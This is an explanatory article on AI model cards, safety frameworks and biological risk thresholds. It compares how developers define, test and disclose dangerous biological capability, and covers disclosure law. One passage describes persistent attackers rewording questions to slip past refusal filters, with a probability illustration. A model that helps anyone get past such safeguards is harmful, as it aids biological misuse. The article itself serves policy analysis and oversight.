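# Model cards and formal risk thresholds for AI models with dual-use biological capability

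## What are model cards, safety frameworks and risk thresholds?

A model card is a public document that an AI developer issues with a new model, describing how the developer tested the model and what risks it found. Some developers call it a "system card". A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for, what level of ability counts as too dangerous (the risk threshold), and what it will do when a model reaches that level. For biology, the card reports how well a model performs on tests relevant to biological weapons, and the framework provides a threshold for judging the results, though not every card refers to one.

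### How model cards grew

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced model cards to address a different problem from biological risk, which was that ordinary machine-learning systems worked worse for some people than for others. Commercial face recognition had failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, and she and her collaborators later showed that such systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women. Any documentation that came with these products gave buyers little warning.

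Mitchell and colleagues proposed a record of one to two pages, with nine sections on matters such as the model's intended use, the data behind it and its known limits. The record centred on test results broken down by group, and by combinations of groups such as age and race together. They wrote two sample cards, one for a program that detects smiles in photographs and one for a program that detects toxic comments. Their template has an entry for "decision thresholds", but the phrase there refers to the cut-off score above which a program reports, say, a smile, not to a level of danger. Google later built software to make the cards easier to produce, which Fang and Miao (2020) announced in *Introducing the Model Card Toolkit for Easier Model Transparency Reporting*.

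Today's model cards are much longer than the ones Mitchell and colleagues proposed, and their biology chapters address what a malicious person could do with a model that works well, rather than for whom a model works badly. Companies now cite the results of chemical and biological tests in their cards to support claims about how dangerous a model is, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the chapter on severe risks begins on page 71, after chapters on health advice, factual errors and other topics. Biology alone takes up pages 7 to 22 of the card for its successor, GPT-6.2, according to *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026). One test in that card uses 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics, and the model has to estimate how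 likely each experiment was to support its hypothesis.

### Why safety frameworks appeared, and why they cover biology

A card describes a model that already exists, and it usually comes out when the developer has decided to release that model. With a safety framework the developer commits itself earlier, before it knows how its next model will score. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve published frameworks, nine of them with capability thresholds. (Californian law and an EU code of practice now ask for frameworks too.)

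How general-purpose models learn partly explains the timing. A chatbot learns virology from the papers, books and online discussions in its training data, even if nobody trains it to be a virologist, and its grasp of the subject improves as models improve. OpenAI wrote in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that its models' limitations had so far given it confidence that they were safe to deploy in the areas it tracked. It expected that models would soon be able to create a meaningful risk of severe harm, and wanted safeguards planned by then.

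Nearly all of the frameworks cover biological risk. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) says that every framework then in METR's collection made some reference to it. But METR's later table lists biological weapons, or a wider category that includes them, for eleven of the twelve companies. The exception is Cohere, whose framework deals with malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outcomes and insecure code.

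Anthropic gives two reasons for singling out biology. A virus can spread far beyond the people an attacker first infects, which most weapons cannot do. Some of the material obstacles have also shrunk, since synthetic DNA costs less than it did and standard laboratory equipment is easier to get, so missing know-how may account for more of the remaining difficulty. Anthropic classes the risk as low-probability and high-impact, and reports that its own staff disagree about its size. OpenAI tracks any capability whose potential harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A deliberately spread epidemic easily meets most of these criteria, but the risk is hard to measure because nobody can test a real attack.

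This knowledge is also dual-use, meaning it is useful both for legitimate research and for causing harm. For example, if a student's cell cultures keep dying after a few days, a model might suggest that she check the incubator's carbon dioxide level, test for contamination and compare a fresh batch of growth medium. A cancer laboratory needs this help every week. Someone who wants living cells in which to grow a virus may need it too, and could ask for it in the same words. A developer that blocks such answers for everyone therefore denies help to a great many honest users.

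The frameworks focus mostly on general-purpose chatbots of this kind. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* contrasts them with biological design tools, specialised programs such as AlphaFold that predict the structure of proteins and are hard to use without training. The two are beginning to merge as chatbots learn to operate these tools for users.

### Six steps from threat to safeguard

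A complete biological risk assessment consists of, in order, a threat model, a capability threshold, a test, an indicative threshold, a determination and safeguards. The example of an invented company, Larkfield, and its chatbot, Heron, can show how each part leads to the next.

A threat model describes a plausible path from the AI system to a catastrophe, including who acts, what they already have, and which obstacle the system removes for them. Larkfield imagines a small group that wants to produce a known pathogen and has undergraduate science training, some money and a year to do it. Larkfield's advisers believe the group would fail in the laboratory without Heron, because experiments go wrong and nobody in the group could work out why.

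Larkfield derives a capability threshold from this, meaning a level of dangerous ability that triggers stated safeguards. Heron reaches the threshold if it can significantly help people with basic scientific training to produce a known biological weapon, compared with the help they could get elsewhere. Six large developers use slight variations on this wording, according to *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which they belong. The word "significantly" has no number attached, and the Forum concedes that developers have to use their judgement. A risk threshold in the strict sense would state how likely and how severe an outcome may be, rather than what a model is able to do. The Forum regards that as the more direct measure but difficult to apply reliably, so most frameworks use capability thresholds, which people loosely call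 risk thresholds.

Larkfield cannot watch real attackers use Heron, so it instead tests the model on 100 unpublished questions. Each question describes a failed experiment, and the model must find the fault. Practising virologists average 40% on the same questions, which gives Larkfield an expert baseline. Larkfield tests a version of Heron that does not refuse dangerous questions, since a determined attacker may find a way round refusals. OpenAI tests its models the same way, with the best supporting software it has, and still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding ways to get more out of existing models.

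Before running the test, Larkfield writes down an indicative threshold of 60%, the score that would be a sign that Heron may have reached the capability threshold. Heron scores 71%. Setting the figure in advance matters because a company that has already seen the 71% could easily find reasons to draw the line at 75%.

The scoring method can determine whether a model falls above or below a threshold. In October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development, with an indicative threshold of 80% on one test of hazardous biological knowledge. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that the model scored 78.3% when OpenAI took its most frequent answer over 32 attempts. OpenAI also calculated a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, reasoning that safety training can hide ability, and the result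 was 85.0%.

A score above the line does not settle the matter. The determination, the developer's stated conclusion on whether the model has reached the capability threshold, takes in other evidence and some judgement. At OpenAI an internal Safety Advisory Group reads the results and can conclude that a model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for deeper study, after which the company's leadership decides. (That was the procedure in the 2025 version. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August 2026 that a new one was on the way.)

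To study Heron further, Larkfield pays for a small trial with novices, but the result is ambiguous. Larkfield cannot show that Heron falls below the threshold, so it treats Heron as having reached it, which is a precautionary classification. Had Heron scored 15% on the test, Larkfield could have tried a rule-out argument: any model able to guide a novice through this work would pass the test, Heron fails it, so Heron lacks the ability. A pass is weaker evidence that a model has the ability. OpenAI accepts in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements, that some tests can help to rule a capability out even though passing them does not establish that the capability is there.

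The wording of real cards sometimes reflects the difference. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the company is "treating" three models as High, the lower of its two thresholds, for biological and chemical risk. For GPT-6.2, OpenAI wrote that it had "determined" that the models meet the High threshold, in a passage the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

The last step is to add safeguards. Larkfield trains Heron to refuse certain requests, filters both questions and answers, and gives only vetted laboratories access to an unfiltered version. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical, the upper threshold, also needs them during development. Developers can relax one safeguard if they strengthen another. GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same underlying ability as OpenAI's main model, GPT-6 Astra, because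 they share the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of questions on the hazardous-knowledge test, compared with 29.2% for Astra, and OpenAI compensates by giving access only to organisations it has approved.

Larkfield can now publish a card that covers every step. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) comes close to this, with separate parts for the tests that bear on High, the tests that bear on Critical, the threat modelling and the safeguards. Or Larkfield can stop at the third step and publish only a table in which Heron scores 71% and virologists score 40%. Readers would learn that Heron beats specialists at finding faults in experiments, but not which attacker Larkfield had in mind, whether 71% was above or below the level that would have worried it, or what it concluded. They also couldn't tell from the table whether Larkfield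 had worked through all six steps in private.

### Knowledge, uplift and risk

It takes separate evidence to show that a model can give correct information, that it helps someone do something, and that it makes a catastrophe more likely, but each claim is easily mistaken for the next.

A question-and-answer test measures what a model knows. Anthropic reports that, within a year, its Claude models went from scoring below virology experts on a test of laboratory troubleshooting to scoring comfortably above them. The scores don't show whether a novice would know what to ask or could carry out the answer in a laboratory.

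Uplift is how much better people perform a task with a model than with the tools they already had, so measuring it takes two groups of people. Anthropic ran trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the other also had Claude without its safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans, and the participants with Claude 4 models scored much higher and made fewer critical mistakes. This is good evidence of uplift in writing plans. In a 2024 pilot of basic laboratory procedures, Anthropic saw no uplift from an earlier Claude, partly, it seems, because the people with only the internet also did surprisingly well. The pilot had eight participants, too few to establish whether Claude provides uplift in laboratory work.

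Risk also depends on factors that no test of a model can measure, such as motive, materials and delivery. Transformer points out that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, but the deadliest biological attack in modern US history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made a chemical weapon, the nerve agent sarin, but released it on the Tokyo subway in 1995 by puncturing plastic bags with umbrella tips. The attack killed 14 people, while an aerosol might have killed hundreds or more. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, however, fears that attacks have been rare because the people with the motive have lacked the skill, and that AI will supply it. The number of doctorates is not evidence against this, since it shows only that skill without motive produces few attacks.

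An invented example shows how risk depends on both the number of attempted attacks and their chance of success. Suppose one serious attempt at a mass-casualty attack occurs every ten years, and each has a 1% chance of success. The expected number of successes is then 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year, or one every thousand years. A model that triples the chance of success for everyone who uses it raises this to 0.003. Filters that deny its help to half of the attackers bring it back to 0.002. If the model also encourages twice as many people to try, the figure doubles again, but if nobody was going to try, the uplift adds nothing. An uplift study can help estimate how much a model raises the chance of success, but not the number of attempts, for which there is very little data. The Frontier Model Forum also notes that information alone may not be enough for an attacker, who still needs a laboratory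 and dangerous materials. It recommends that developers use the capability threshold mainly to decide when to assess a model further or add safeguards.

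## How do developers define dangerous biological capability?

Most safety frameworks define dangerous biological capability as the ability to help people without specialist training make a known biological weapon. Several add a higher level for helping people, usually experts, make new weapons. The frameworks differ on who counts as a novice, what they compare the model's help with, and how much help is too much.

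### Help for novices with known weapons

OpenAI's lower threshold, High, is typical. A model reaches High if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant field. "Counterfactual" means that OpenAI counts only help beyond what the novice could get from unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. OpenAI expects a model at this level to make terrorist attacks with known agents more likely and more frequent, so it requires security controls during development as well as safeguards before release.

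That wording dates from April 2025. OpenAI announced a rewrite on 18 August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but does not seem to have published it by mid-November. In October, Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* still used OpenAI's April 2025 definitions, and OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2, dated 17 November, groups its biology tests under the same two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, repeats both definitions almost word for word as its Tiers 2 and 3. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the older framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

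Anthropic's earlier threshold, CBRN-3, was more specific about the attacker. A model reached CBRN-3 if it could "significantly assist" people with a basic background in science or engineering in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic compared what these people could achieve with full access to the model against what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023, assuming they had funding and up to a year. A model that reached CBRN-3 needed safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), though people often use that name for the threshold itself.

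According to the online history of Anthropic's policy (Anthropic, 2026), the company planned in October 2024 for those safeguards to include rules on who gets access, filters that check questions and answers as they appear, slower monitoring of what the filters let through, and quick repairs when someone finds a way round the defences. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* from that period also called for a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model did not need even stronger safeguards.

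Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. *CB Threat Models*, an online summary, describes the newer threshold for known weapons, CB-1, as the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to create or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". The attacker is much the same as under CBRN-3, for example someone with an undergraduate science degree. But CB-1 excludes nuclear and radiological weapons and covers only weapons that could cause a catastrophe, while the sentence defining CBRN-3 covered weapons of any size. The summary's wording of CB-1 also has no baseline year or time limit, so it is harder to turn into an experiment than the CBRN-3 definition.

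Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the May 2025 wording, which the Frontier Model Forum reproduces in its brief, a model reaches the biological threshold if it can "significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols", and so substantially increase that actor's ability to cause a mass-casualty event. This describes the attacker by resources instead of training, so a virologist working alone with little money would fit the description but is hardly a novice in OpenAI's sense. The 2025 framework required a safety case before general release, which is a written argument that the safeguards had made the risk acceptable.

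Meta starts from the outcome of an attack. Its 2025 framework describes scenarios, such as small groups of low or moderate skill becoming able to carry out complex laboratory protocols consistently, and Meta assesses how much a model would contribute to them. The Forum calls this an outcome-based threshold. This approach ties the test to an actual harm, but the scenarios are hard to write realistically and to evaluate. The 2025 rules required Meta to keep a model at the high level inside the company until safeguards reduced the risk, and to stop developing a model at the critical level.

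### How much do the companies agree?

In May 2025, after discussions with people from universities, industry and government, the Forum described the similar thresholds of its six member companies as an emerging consensus. The shared idea is that a model becomes dangerous when its knowledge, troubleshooting or instructions meaningfully reduce the expertise, resources or time a low-skilled attacker would need. The Forum found full agreement only that it is important to measure how much models help low-skilled attackers.

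Developers agree on the type of danger but not on the level at which it becomes unacceptable. Microsoft, for example, rates a model High if it gives someone with a science education meaningful help in developing and delivering a known weapon, and Critical if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person. OpenAI has no separate level for people with less training than its novices, and reserves Critical for new biological agents and for work that a model completes without people. Two companies could therefore both rate a model "High" but mean different abilities, or use different labels for the same ability.

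Developers also disagree about the baseline for measuring how much a model helps. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold used those available in 2023, but Amazon and Meta use whatever else is available now. Suppose 2% of novices would succeed at a dangerous task with 2021 tools, 10% with the chatbots already on the market, and 11% with a new model. The new model adds nine percentage points over OpenAI's baseline but only one over a current baseline. The Forum warns that a moving baseline can hide a dangerous rise in absolute ability, because each model adds little to the one before it.

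A fixed baseline can instead overstate the danger a new model adds. If freely available chatbots already far exceed the tools of 2021, almost every new model will cross a threshold based on that year, including one that adds nothing to what an attacker can download today. The Forum therefore thinks a fixed year may prove too inflexible in the long run. Both comparisons are useful, since developers can measure how much danger has built up against the fixed baseline and how much a particular release would add against the current one.

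### Help for experts with new weapons

OpenAI's upper threshold, Critical, has two alternative conditions. A model reaches it if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in the most serious class listed by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). A model also reaches it if, once connected to laboratory tools, it can engineer or synthesise a new biological threat or a known, regulated one from start to finish without human intervention.

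OpenAI associates its Critical capability level with attacks that could kill millions of people. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls, which it had not done when it wrote the rule. OpenAI also promises to contribute to public policy and pandemic preparedness, presumably because safeguards on its own model can't protect against models built by others.

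Anthropic has repeatedly reworded its upper threshold. In March 2025 it added CBRN-4, which covered models that could substantially increase the ability of moderately resourced state programmes to make weapons. A later version, CB-2, referred to help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", which need not belong to a state. Anthropic changed the threshold again on 26 May 2026. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in company documents, a model now meets the threshold only if it can stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new biological or chemical weapon.

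ConductAtlas reports that Anthropic regards this change as a clarification, not a substantive change. Anthropic writes in its own history that the new wording should "better track the threat model of concern". But the two wordings can lead to different results. For example, a model might reduce a competent team's work from three years to one by handling the analysis, while the team still has to solve the hardest scientific problem itself. That model would plausibly be over the old threshold, because it clearly assisted an expert-backed team, but under the new one, because it did not replace a world-leading specialist from beginning to end.

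There is still a reasonable case for the change. Experts benefit from almost any good research tool, including a literature search, so a threshold based on helping them could catch models that add very little danger. Requiring the model to replace rare expertise focuses the threshold on what most teams lack. However, a model could then make existing experts considerably more dangerous before it reached the threshold.

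The table compares the main definitions. The entries for Google DeepMind and Meta use their 2025 frameworks. The entry for xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, differs because xAI limits the answers its system gives.

| Developer and level | Whom the model helps | With what | How much help | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Known biological or chemical threats | "Meaningful", compared with 2021 tools | Misuse safeguards before release; security controls |
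| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone | A highly dangerous new threat; for a model working alone, a regulated or new one | Enough to enable development, or to complete the work without people | A halt to development until adequate safeguards are specified |
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 (superseded) | People with a basic science or engineering background | CBRN weapons | "Significantly", compared with 2023 online resources | ASL-3 safeguards and a follow-up assessment |
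| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background | Chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophe, known types | "Significantly" | Possible additional safeguards |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Developers of new weapons who lack world-leading expertise | New chemical or biological weapons | Enough to replace that expertise from end to end | Possible additional safeguards |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Low-resourced actors | Dual-use protocols that could lead to mass casualties | "Significantly", with a "substantial" increase in ability | A safety case before general release |
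| Meta (2025) | Small groups of low or moderate skill | Complex biological and chemical work | Enough for them to succeed, or to perform protocols consistently | No release at the high level until risk falls; a halt at the critical level |
| xAI (2025) | Anyone using the deployed system | Restricted questions | Answers to fewer than one in twenty | Safeguards strong enough to stay under the ceiling |

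### Capability, remaining risk and test scores

A developer can set a threshold for a model's capabilities, its test scores, or its residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards. OpenAI's governance framework uses all three. Its tiers describe capabilities, and before a release OpenAI compares test results with performance levels it chose in advance, then judges whether the residual risk is acceptable.

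Heron, a hypothetical chatbot from Larkfield, scored above its indicative threshold, and Larkfield treated it as having reached the capability threshold. Filters and user vetting do not change either fact, because the underlying model keeps the same capabilities. But these safeguards may lower the remaining risk enough for Larkfield to release Heron. A report that Heron "crossed a biological threshold" would therefore be correct, but it would not establish that releasing Heron was reckless.

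OpenAI quantifies the severity of harm, but its documents use different numbers. Under the Preparedness Framework, harm counts as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The governance framework follows legal definitions and includes a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. An attack that killed 200 people would count under the governance framework but fall below the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm. Neither document gives a probability at which such a risk becomes unacceptable.

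xAI's approach is closest to a threshold on remaining risk, expressed as a test score. It gives the finished system a set of restricted questions, such as requests for help with biological weapons, and measures how often the system answers. Its 2025 framework reportedly set the ceiling at one in twenty, though xAI may have changed the figure since. The test includes whatever refusals and filters xAI has added, so a more capable model can pass as easily as a weak one if its safeguards work.

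A ceiling on the answer rate has the advantages of being a number and applying to the system that the public uses. The answer rate also distinguishes between products that a capability threshold would treat alike, such as GPT-Rosalind-6 and the less permissive GPT-6 Astra.

xAI's answer rate does not measure how dangerous the answers are, and it depends on which questions xAI chooses. A system that answers 4% of questions passes whether those answers contain textbook facts or the solution to the hardest step in making a weapon. A low average rate also need not mean a low chance of success for a persistent attacker, who can reword a question and ask again. If each rewording had an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one answer after *n* attempts would be 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or about 51% after 14 attempts and 90% after 45. This is only an illustration, because real attempts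 are not independent. A filter may block every version of a question, or a single trick may defeat it every time.

Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. It sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line at a level of risk that they consider intolerable. A model below the yellow line can go into routine use with monitoring. Between the lines it needs stronger safeguards and a more controlled release, and beyond the red line the developer should suspend development, deployment or both. The yellow line is much like an indicative threshold, because it prompts action before anyone has shown that the model is dangerous. Deciding where to draw each line still requires judgement.

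Some rules avoid that judgement by setting a threshold on the amount of computation used to train a model. The Forum notes that such a threshold is easy to apply and can be used before anyone has tested the model. But it is a poor guide to danger, since more computation doesn't always produce a more dangerous model. Capability thresholds track danger more closely, but they require tests to show whether a model has reached them.

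To clarify the threshold, the Forum lists abilities that developers should examine together, including reasoning about ideas for new threats, helping to acquire materials, troubleshooting protocols, assisting with a weapon's release, and doing biological research independently. But a model is supposed to raise concern when it performs these tasks "significantly better" than other resources, so the indicators are vague in the same way as the threshold.

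### How much help is "significant"?

The wording would leave room for disagreement even if measurement were perfect. Suppose Larkfield knew that 4% of science graduates would succeed in producing a known pathogen within a year using only the internet, and that 9% would succeed if they also had Heron. The success rate more than doubles, which sounds like significant help under Anthropic's CB-1, but 91% of the graduates still fail. OpenAI asks whether the assistance "enables" novices to create a threat. Heron does this for five graduates in a hundred, but doesn't change the outcome for most of them.

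Amazon's wording is clearer. Its threshold requires that a non-expert could "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon, and a 9% success rate is not reliable. Meta's reference to performing protocols "consistently" suggests a similar requirement. Heron could therefore be above Anthropic's threshold, below Amazon's and open to debate under OpenAI's, even though everyone agreed on the facts.

Suppose that Heron leaves the success rate unchanged but cuts the time needed from ten months to five. Anthropic's old test gave attackers up to a year, so a count of who succeeded by the end would show no uplift. The Forum's description of the consensus includes reductions in time, so the same result could count as crossing the threshold. The time saved might matter a great deal in practice, because police have less opportunity to discover a shorter project.

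OpenAI's governance framework gives examples that are more concrete than "meaningful" alone. In Tier 1, the lowest, a model may give step-by-step instructions with specific parameters and solve common laboratory problems. In Tier 2, its help resembles a conversation with a specialist, is difficult for a non-specialist to find elsewhere, and enables successful troubleshooting. A model that fixes most common problems and some unusual ones would still fall between the two tiers, and the examples don't specify how many unusual problems it must fix to reach Tier 2.

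Developers leave the words unquantified partly because a sensible limit on uplift depends on the number of attempted attacks, which nobody can estimate well. Heron's extra five percentage points would lead to one more success every 200 years if one group tried each decade, but one every two years if ten groups tried each year. The Forum adds that developers do not yet know which combination of test results shows that a model has crossed the threshold.

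Anthropic has had trouble with a numerical commitment before. Its original policy called for tests with a sixfold safety margin to allow for further scaling of a model, which implied more precision than the science supported. Anthropic later admitted that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the margin and that its methods could not predict it confidently. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead, and it changed the policy.

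Numerical thresholds can also be ambiguous. Anthropic's threshold for AI research referred to compressing two years of progress into one, and readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities advance or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of advance. In biology, a rule that a model must not "double the chance of success" would similarly leave unclear whose chance is meant, at which task, and compared with what.

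OpenAI uses a number for AI self-improvement, where it can observe the outcome. One of its criteria for the Critical level is that a model produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. The company could check this against its own research records. It has no comparable record of biological attacks and can't create one by experiment.

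These are good reasons not to invent a precise limit, but the Forum itself says that subjectivity makes it hard to compare safety between companies, and it suggests that they try to agree on what "significant" means. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a 2024 comparison of company policy with government guidance, criticised Anthropic for sometimes using a relative standard, such as keeping the risk of misuse with AI roughly equal to the risk without it. Such a standard permits more danger when the background risk rises. IAPS preferred absolute limits, and cited yearly probabilities between 0.01% and 0.00000001%. The top of that range is a million times the bottom, so choosing an absolute limit still takes a lot of judgment.

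Developers could make their thresholds much easier to test without settling on a single number for acceptable risk. CBRN-3 specified the attacker's education, the time available and the resources to compare the model against, though it did not define "significantly". A company could also say in advance whether it counts faster work as uplift, and whether it is concerned with the average novice or the few most successful ones. Two assessors would then be measuring the same thing, though with the same evidence they might still disagree about how much help is too much.

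## What are developers expected to publish?

Developers have made a voluntary pledge to governments and promises in their own safety frameworks, and many have committed to follow an EU code of practice. Three American states have also passed laws on the subject. To judge a model card against these expectations, a reader can check whether each one requires the developer to have a threshold, to publish it, and to state whether a particular model has reached it. Nearly all call for a threshold that the public can read, at least in summary. None explicitly calls for the model card to state whether the model has reached the threshold, though most come close.

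### The Seoul commitments

The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024 agreed to "set out thresholds at which severe risks" would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to assess whether their models had breached them. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the text in AGORA's online archive of AI laws and policies, allows a company to define a threshold by a model's capabilities, by an estimate of risk, or by other factors such as safeguards. The company should explain how it chose the threshold and give examples of situations in which the risk would be intolerable. The text does not mention biological weapons, so Cohere could sign it and then publish a framework that leaves them out.

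The signatories promised to publish their frameworks, including the thresholds, before the next summit, in France in February 2025. They also promised "public transparency on the implementation" of their commitments. A company may withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or reveal more sensitive commercial information than the benefit to society justifies, but it should still share those details with trusted parties such as its home government.

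The commitments are less clear about whether a company must announce that a particular model has reached a threshold. Companies commit to checking models against thresholds and to being transparent about how they carry out the commitments, which suggests that they should disclose the results at some point. But the text sets no date for disclosure and does not ask for a separate statement on each model. A table of biology scores would partly meet a separate commitment to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations" and appropriate uses. The commitments are voluntary, apply only to general-purpose frontier systems, and carry no penalty.

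### What developers promise in their own frameworks

OpenAI says in its Preparedness Framework that for "major deployments" it will release the scope of its testing, its capability evaluations in each category it tracks, its reasons for deploying, and any other information that was decisive. If the model is beyond the High threshold, OpenAI will also describe the safeguards. It may redact or summarise these disclosures where necessary, for example to protect intellectual property or safety.

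OpenAI does not expressly promise to publish its determination of whether a model has reached High, but it could hardly keep its other promises without doing so. Only a model that has reached High needs safeguards before release, so an honest account of the decision has to include that determination. The list does not mention indicative thresholds, so OpenAI could publish a score of 78% without disclosing that it had chosen 80% in advance as the warning sign.

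OpenAI keeps much of the record behind a card internal, including the Safety Advisory Group's reasons for its decision. It offers employees, but not the public, a summary of the results and the recommendation on request. It promises to say so publicly if it relaxes its safeguards because a competitor has released an equally capable model without comparable protection.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework had a narrower provision. The company aimed to inform governments if a model reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. That could give officials an important warning, but it does not guarantee that a model card will report a result, especially if the company has concluded that there is no danger.

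### The delayed card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public as an "experimental" version without a model card. Google told the news site TechCrunch that it had tested the model for safety and would publish a card once the model was generally available. It published the card about three weeks later, on 16 April. Outside researchers complained that the card had little information on dangerous capabilities and did not mention Google's own safety framework. Google published a fuller version later that month.

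In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. The company told Time magazine that it was fulfilling them, and that the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers had taken part in rigorous safety checks of Gemini 2.5.

Google's reply is a good answer to the charge that it released an untested model, which would have broken the commitment to assess risks before deployment. It is a weaker answer on transparency, because people could use the model before Google had published anything about the test results. But the Seoul text sets no deadline for publication, so Google could plausibly argue that releasing a model card three weeks later was soon enough. The "experimental" label helps Google less, since a malicious user gets the same help from a model whatever the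 company calls it.

### California's SB 53

California has since set a deadline by law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill the year before. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes SB 53 as a "very light-touch" bill that uses transparency to make developers safe and accountable.

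Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), only large "frontier developers" have to publish a safety framework. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, including later fine-tuning. It counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The framework must describe how the developer approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The requirement presupposes that large developers have thresholds, but lets them decide what those thresholds are.

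Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer need only include basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. It may put this information in a model card.

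The legal definition of deployment would make Google's argument about an experimental release harder to sustain. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. The definition excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, which covers outside testers. That exception would be hard to apply to an experimental public release, because most members of the public would be using the model for their own work rather than evaluating it.

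Developers do not have to publish a report on a model they use only internally, but large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from that use, normally every three months. The law exempts these assessments from public-records requests, so a company could tell the state, but not the public, that an unreleased model had crossed a biological threshold.

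#### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Developers have to report on assessments of catastrophic risk. California's SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. For biology, the incident must involve a model "providing expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a weapon. This definition depends on the quality of the help, whereas most developers' thresholds depend on who receives it. A model that gave a novice competent but less than expert help might therefore reach a company's threshold without posing a catastrophic risk under SB 53.

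The definition also sets its own baseline by excluding information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the legal term for a general-purpose model of this kind. Larkfield can therefore disregard a protocol that Heron gives its users if a textbook contains the same protocol, but not if the only other source is a competitor's chatbot. Amazon and Meta, which compare a new model with everything else now available, would include the competitor's chatbot in the baseline.

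#### Redactions and penalties

A developer may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It could therefore withhold the details of a dangerous biology test. The developer must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

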